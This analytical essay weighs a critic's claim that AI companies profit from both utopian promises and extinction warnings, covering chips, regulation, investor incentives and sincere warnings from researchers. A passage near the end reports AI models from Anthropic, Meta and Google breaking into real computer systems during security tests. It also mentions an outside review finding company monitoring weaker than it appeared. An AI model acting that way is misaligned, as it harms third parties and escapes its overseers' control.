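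GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reported that Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 through their cloud services within days of the panic over the model. Many customers who used it were therefore still paying the same cloud companies. Amazon has the same reason to give Ergo away, since people who use it may rent Amazon's computers. Cheaper models can also strengthen the hardware companies, because people use more AI when it costs less. A year after the DeepSeek sell-off, Reinicke's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* called it a knee-jerk reaction.

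Only other chips could really challenge Nvidia. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. That gives Chinese companies an alternative to Nvidia, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia does, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

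Scarce hardware also complicates Kampmark's remedy. If all countries did agree to limit AI, they would need a way to check who was exceeding the limits. Inspectors can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can count chips and visit large data centres, which is easier when a few companies make the chips and own the buildings. Having many chipmakers and small data centres would spread power more widely but make his limits harder to enforce. He would also need an international body to do the checking, and he thinks the United Nations is "in a muddle".

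## Do promises of utopia and warnings of doom both serve the AI industry?

Kampmark wants every country to help limit AI, but he is scornful when AI companies propose limits themselves. He argues that they "have it all ways", getting rich by promising a utopia and also gaining from forecasts of terror, even as they keep releasing the models they warn about.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has both promised utopia and warned of doom. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Goudarzi (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sixteen months later he published a manifesto promising "massive prosperity" and a future too bright to describe, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). Mauritius Times' *The Intelligence Age* adds that Altman thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be a "few thousand days" away.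 He expected the new era to fix the climate, build a space colony and discover all of physics. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but not on that scale.

The premise that warnings of doom serve the AI industry is harder to defend. Companies do not usually win customers by telling them that the product may kill them, so Kampmark needs to explain how such warnings benefit the industry.

### How a warning can pay

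A warning of doom may work as advertising. Suppose it convinces an investor that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, which would make her shares worthless. That risk alone cuts what she should pay for them by 10%. But if the warning also convinces her that the company will earn twice as much in the other 90% of cases, she should pay 80% more than before.

Two days before Kampmark's September column, the investor Michael Burry accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fear to build hype before possible share sales, as IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reported. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, says much the same about the alarm over one of Anthropic's models, and thinks many smaller models are just as capable. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated its lead, but this is hardly reassuring, because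 smaller models are easier to obtain. Kampmark comes close to calling the warnings advertising when he accuses executives of sowing fear while hawking their firms.

Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Critics of the 2023 statement pointed to biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and heavy use of resources, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Kampmark has written about some of these harms, but his quoted attacks on the companies' warnings do not accuse the companies of hiding anything. His column on the OpenAI lawsuits is slight evidence against the distraction theory, since he published it six weeks after the extinction debate had reached millions of people.

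Warnings of doom might also bring rules that favour large AI companies. A mandatory US$5 million audit, for example, would cost OpenAI about 0.04% of its 2025 revenue, but would cost a start-up with sales of US$10 million half its revenue. Gizmodo recalls executives telling Congress how frightening AI was, "practically begging for regulation", while selling it to the government. Kampmark objects that the companies offer to regulate what they build, but he doesn't mention small competitors there. Whether large companies benefit also depends on the rule. A cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model would restrict the leaders first and leave most start-ups unaffected.

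James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a benefit to the industry that is closer to Kampmark's complaint about elites. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the future to a small group of technologists. On this account, companies gain authority from such warnings, and that authority may last longer than a high share price.

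### What Bender and Doctorow add

Kampmark was not the first to suggest that both hope and fear make AI look impressive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) observed that optimists and pessimists agreed on AI's immense power, which it called a "self-serving view" for people who work on it. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, treats the pairing of apocalypse with a quasi-religious calling as one of four building blocks of the hype, along with the spectacle of a battle among technology giants.

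In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, traces the term to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer project at Dartmouth. They needed a label that would cover a varied set of problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from the rival field of cybernetics. She argues that the term still covers unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict protein shapes and programs that play chess, and that grouping them makes it seem as if one machine can do everything. She adds that people who talk earnestly about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

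Her argument counts against both the promises and the warnings, since both treat AI as a single thing that is coming. But the origin of a name is weak evidence about what models can do seventy years later, and her complaint about grouping is somewhat weaker now that one model can complete many kinds of freelance project. Kampmark doesn't go as far as she does, since he writes about AI as something real enough to kill people.

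The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow is closer to Kampmark's view. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) called AI a bubble nearly three years before Kampmark called the companies overvalued. In a passage on Slashdot, he complains that policymakers are busy with "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which matter if the bubble doesn't pop, while very few people are discussing what could be salvaged if it does. He too argues that these debates distract from a danger, but the danger he has in mind is a crash.

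Doctorow also calls workers who serve machines "reverse centaurs". Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* explains that a "centaur" is a person helped by a machine, while a reverse centaur works as the machine's appendage, such as an Amazon driver surrounded by AI cameras. Kampmark's officer, who merely consumes data while a weapon selects its targets, is in the same position as the driver.

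Doctorow thinks the warnings are a sham because the big companies aren't really scared of their products. Kampmark's main addition is to accuse the companies of self-interest while also believing in the danger. He did the same with AI surveillance in *Normal Intrusions*, where he wrote that companies and governments watch people for efficiency and profit and call it "security". There too, sellers profit from a fear that may be partly justified.

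### Are the warnings true?

Even if AI companies gain when people fear AI, that doesn't show whether the danger is real. If their executives would give the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, those warnings are not evidence either way. At most, Kampmark's argument shows that readers should ignore what AI executives say about danger and look for better sources.

Some people who warn of doom have no obvious commercial motive. The writer Andrew Doyle cites Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's models. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 and later put the odds of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10% to 20%. Some of Doyle's other examples are less independent of the industry. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", but then joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma's warning is hard to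 explain by commercial interest. He quit his job leading a safeguards team at Anthropic in February 2026, declared that "the world is in peril" and announced that he would study poetry.

The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting models to have the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed that he and his colleagues believe this. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger has a stake in Anthropic's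 success, but he was endorsing an attack on his employer, so his statement is unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

All this is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's figure implies at least 1% a year, and Hinton's between about 0.35% and 0.75%. Nobody can run an experiment to decide between them, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Kampmark could fairly object to anyone who presents such numbers as measurements.

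Lesser dangers are easier to document. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

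These cases are a long way from extinction, but models from three companies did damage outside the test that nobody had asked for. The companies were also careless, as Kampmark says they are. Few business customers will want to pay for a model after a break-in shows that it may ignore signs that it should stop, even if, as a cynic might reply, the break-in also advertises the model's skill.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a better test because METR checked the company's claims from outside. If Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell its models, an outside reviewer should find the report too alarming, but METR found nearly the opposite. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's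 safeguards and training. It was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

Anthropic's chief executive warns about future models, while the company's risk report reassures readers about its current ones. That reassurance is awkward for anyone who thinks the warnings are merely hype, but Kampmark could use it to support his argument. A customer who believes both the warnings and the report will conclude that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful and that today's version is safe to buy. That conclusion would suit a company that wanted to "have it all ways", but a company that honestly believed both claims would publish the same documents.

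### What have the warnings cost?

The warnings may have begun as a sales technique, but the industry has lost control of them, and they have also made it enemies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doesn't believe the predictions of doom, but he now wants intervention against the companies because hearing Anthropic employees imply that they would risk catastrophe was his "last straw". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders told the public their product might replace people or do worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained about irresponsible talk after at least one attack on Altman's home.

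Amodei's September essay on slowing down, which Altman and Musk welcomed, appears to have done AI companies little harm, though it at first seemed a riskier warning for them than others. *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by 17 September, the day Kampmark's column appeared, Trump had dismissed talk of a threat to humanity as a hoax. Companies that want federal contracts and land do not want a president's scorn, but twelve days later he signed the voluntary accord with them, and in November investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering. Nvidia's shares fell heavily that autumn, but the essay was not Nvidia's and the fall had other possible causes.

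Kampmark's side has a good reply even if the essay did hurt Anthropic somewhat. If every AI company slowed down equally, the leaders would stay ahead, and Anthropic was one of them. It could also spend less on chips while keeping its customers. Slowing down alone would have been a much more convincing sign of sincerity, because rivals would have taken its business, but Anthropic did not do that. It released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after the essay, much as Kampmark had predicted when he said that the companies unleash their models anyway.

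The release doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. If he believes that his rivals will go on regardless, he may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, just as a country may want disarmament but keep its weapons until others give up theirs. Self-interest is also too easy an explanation for supporting a slowdown, which would help a leading company keep its lead and give the others time to catch up. Axios noted in early 2024 that Musk was already warning about AI while racing to build his own model.

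Kampmark's argument has the same weakness, because it leaves an AI company with no way to show good faith except perhaps by closing. He treats a promise as greed, a warning as a gambit and a release as proof that the warning was empty. His test would be fairer if he named something that an honest company would do and a cynical one would not, such as lobbying for a binding cap on its own largest models.
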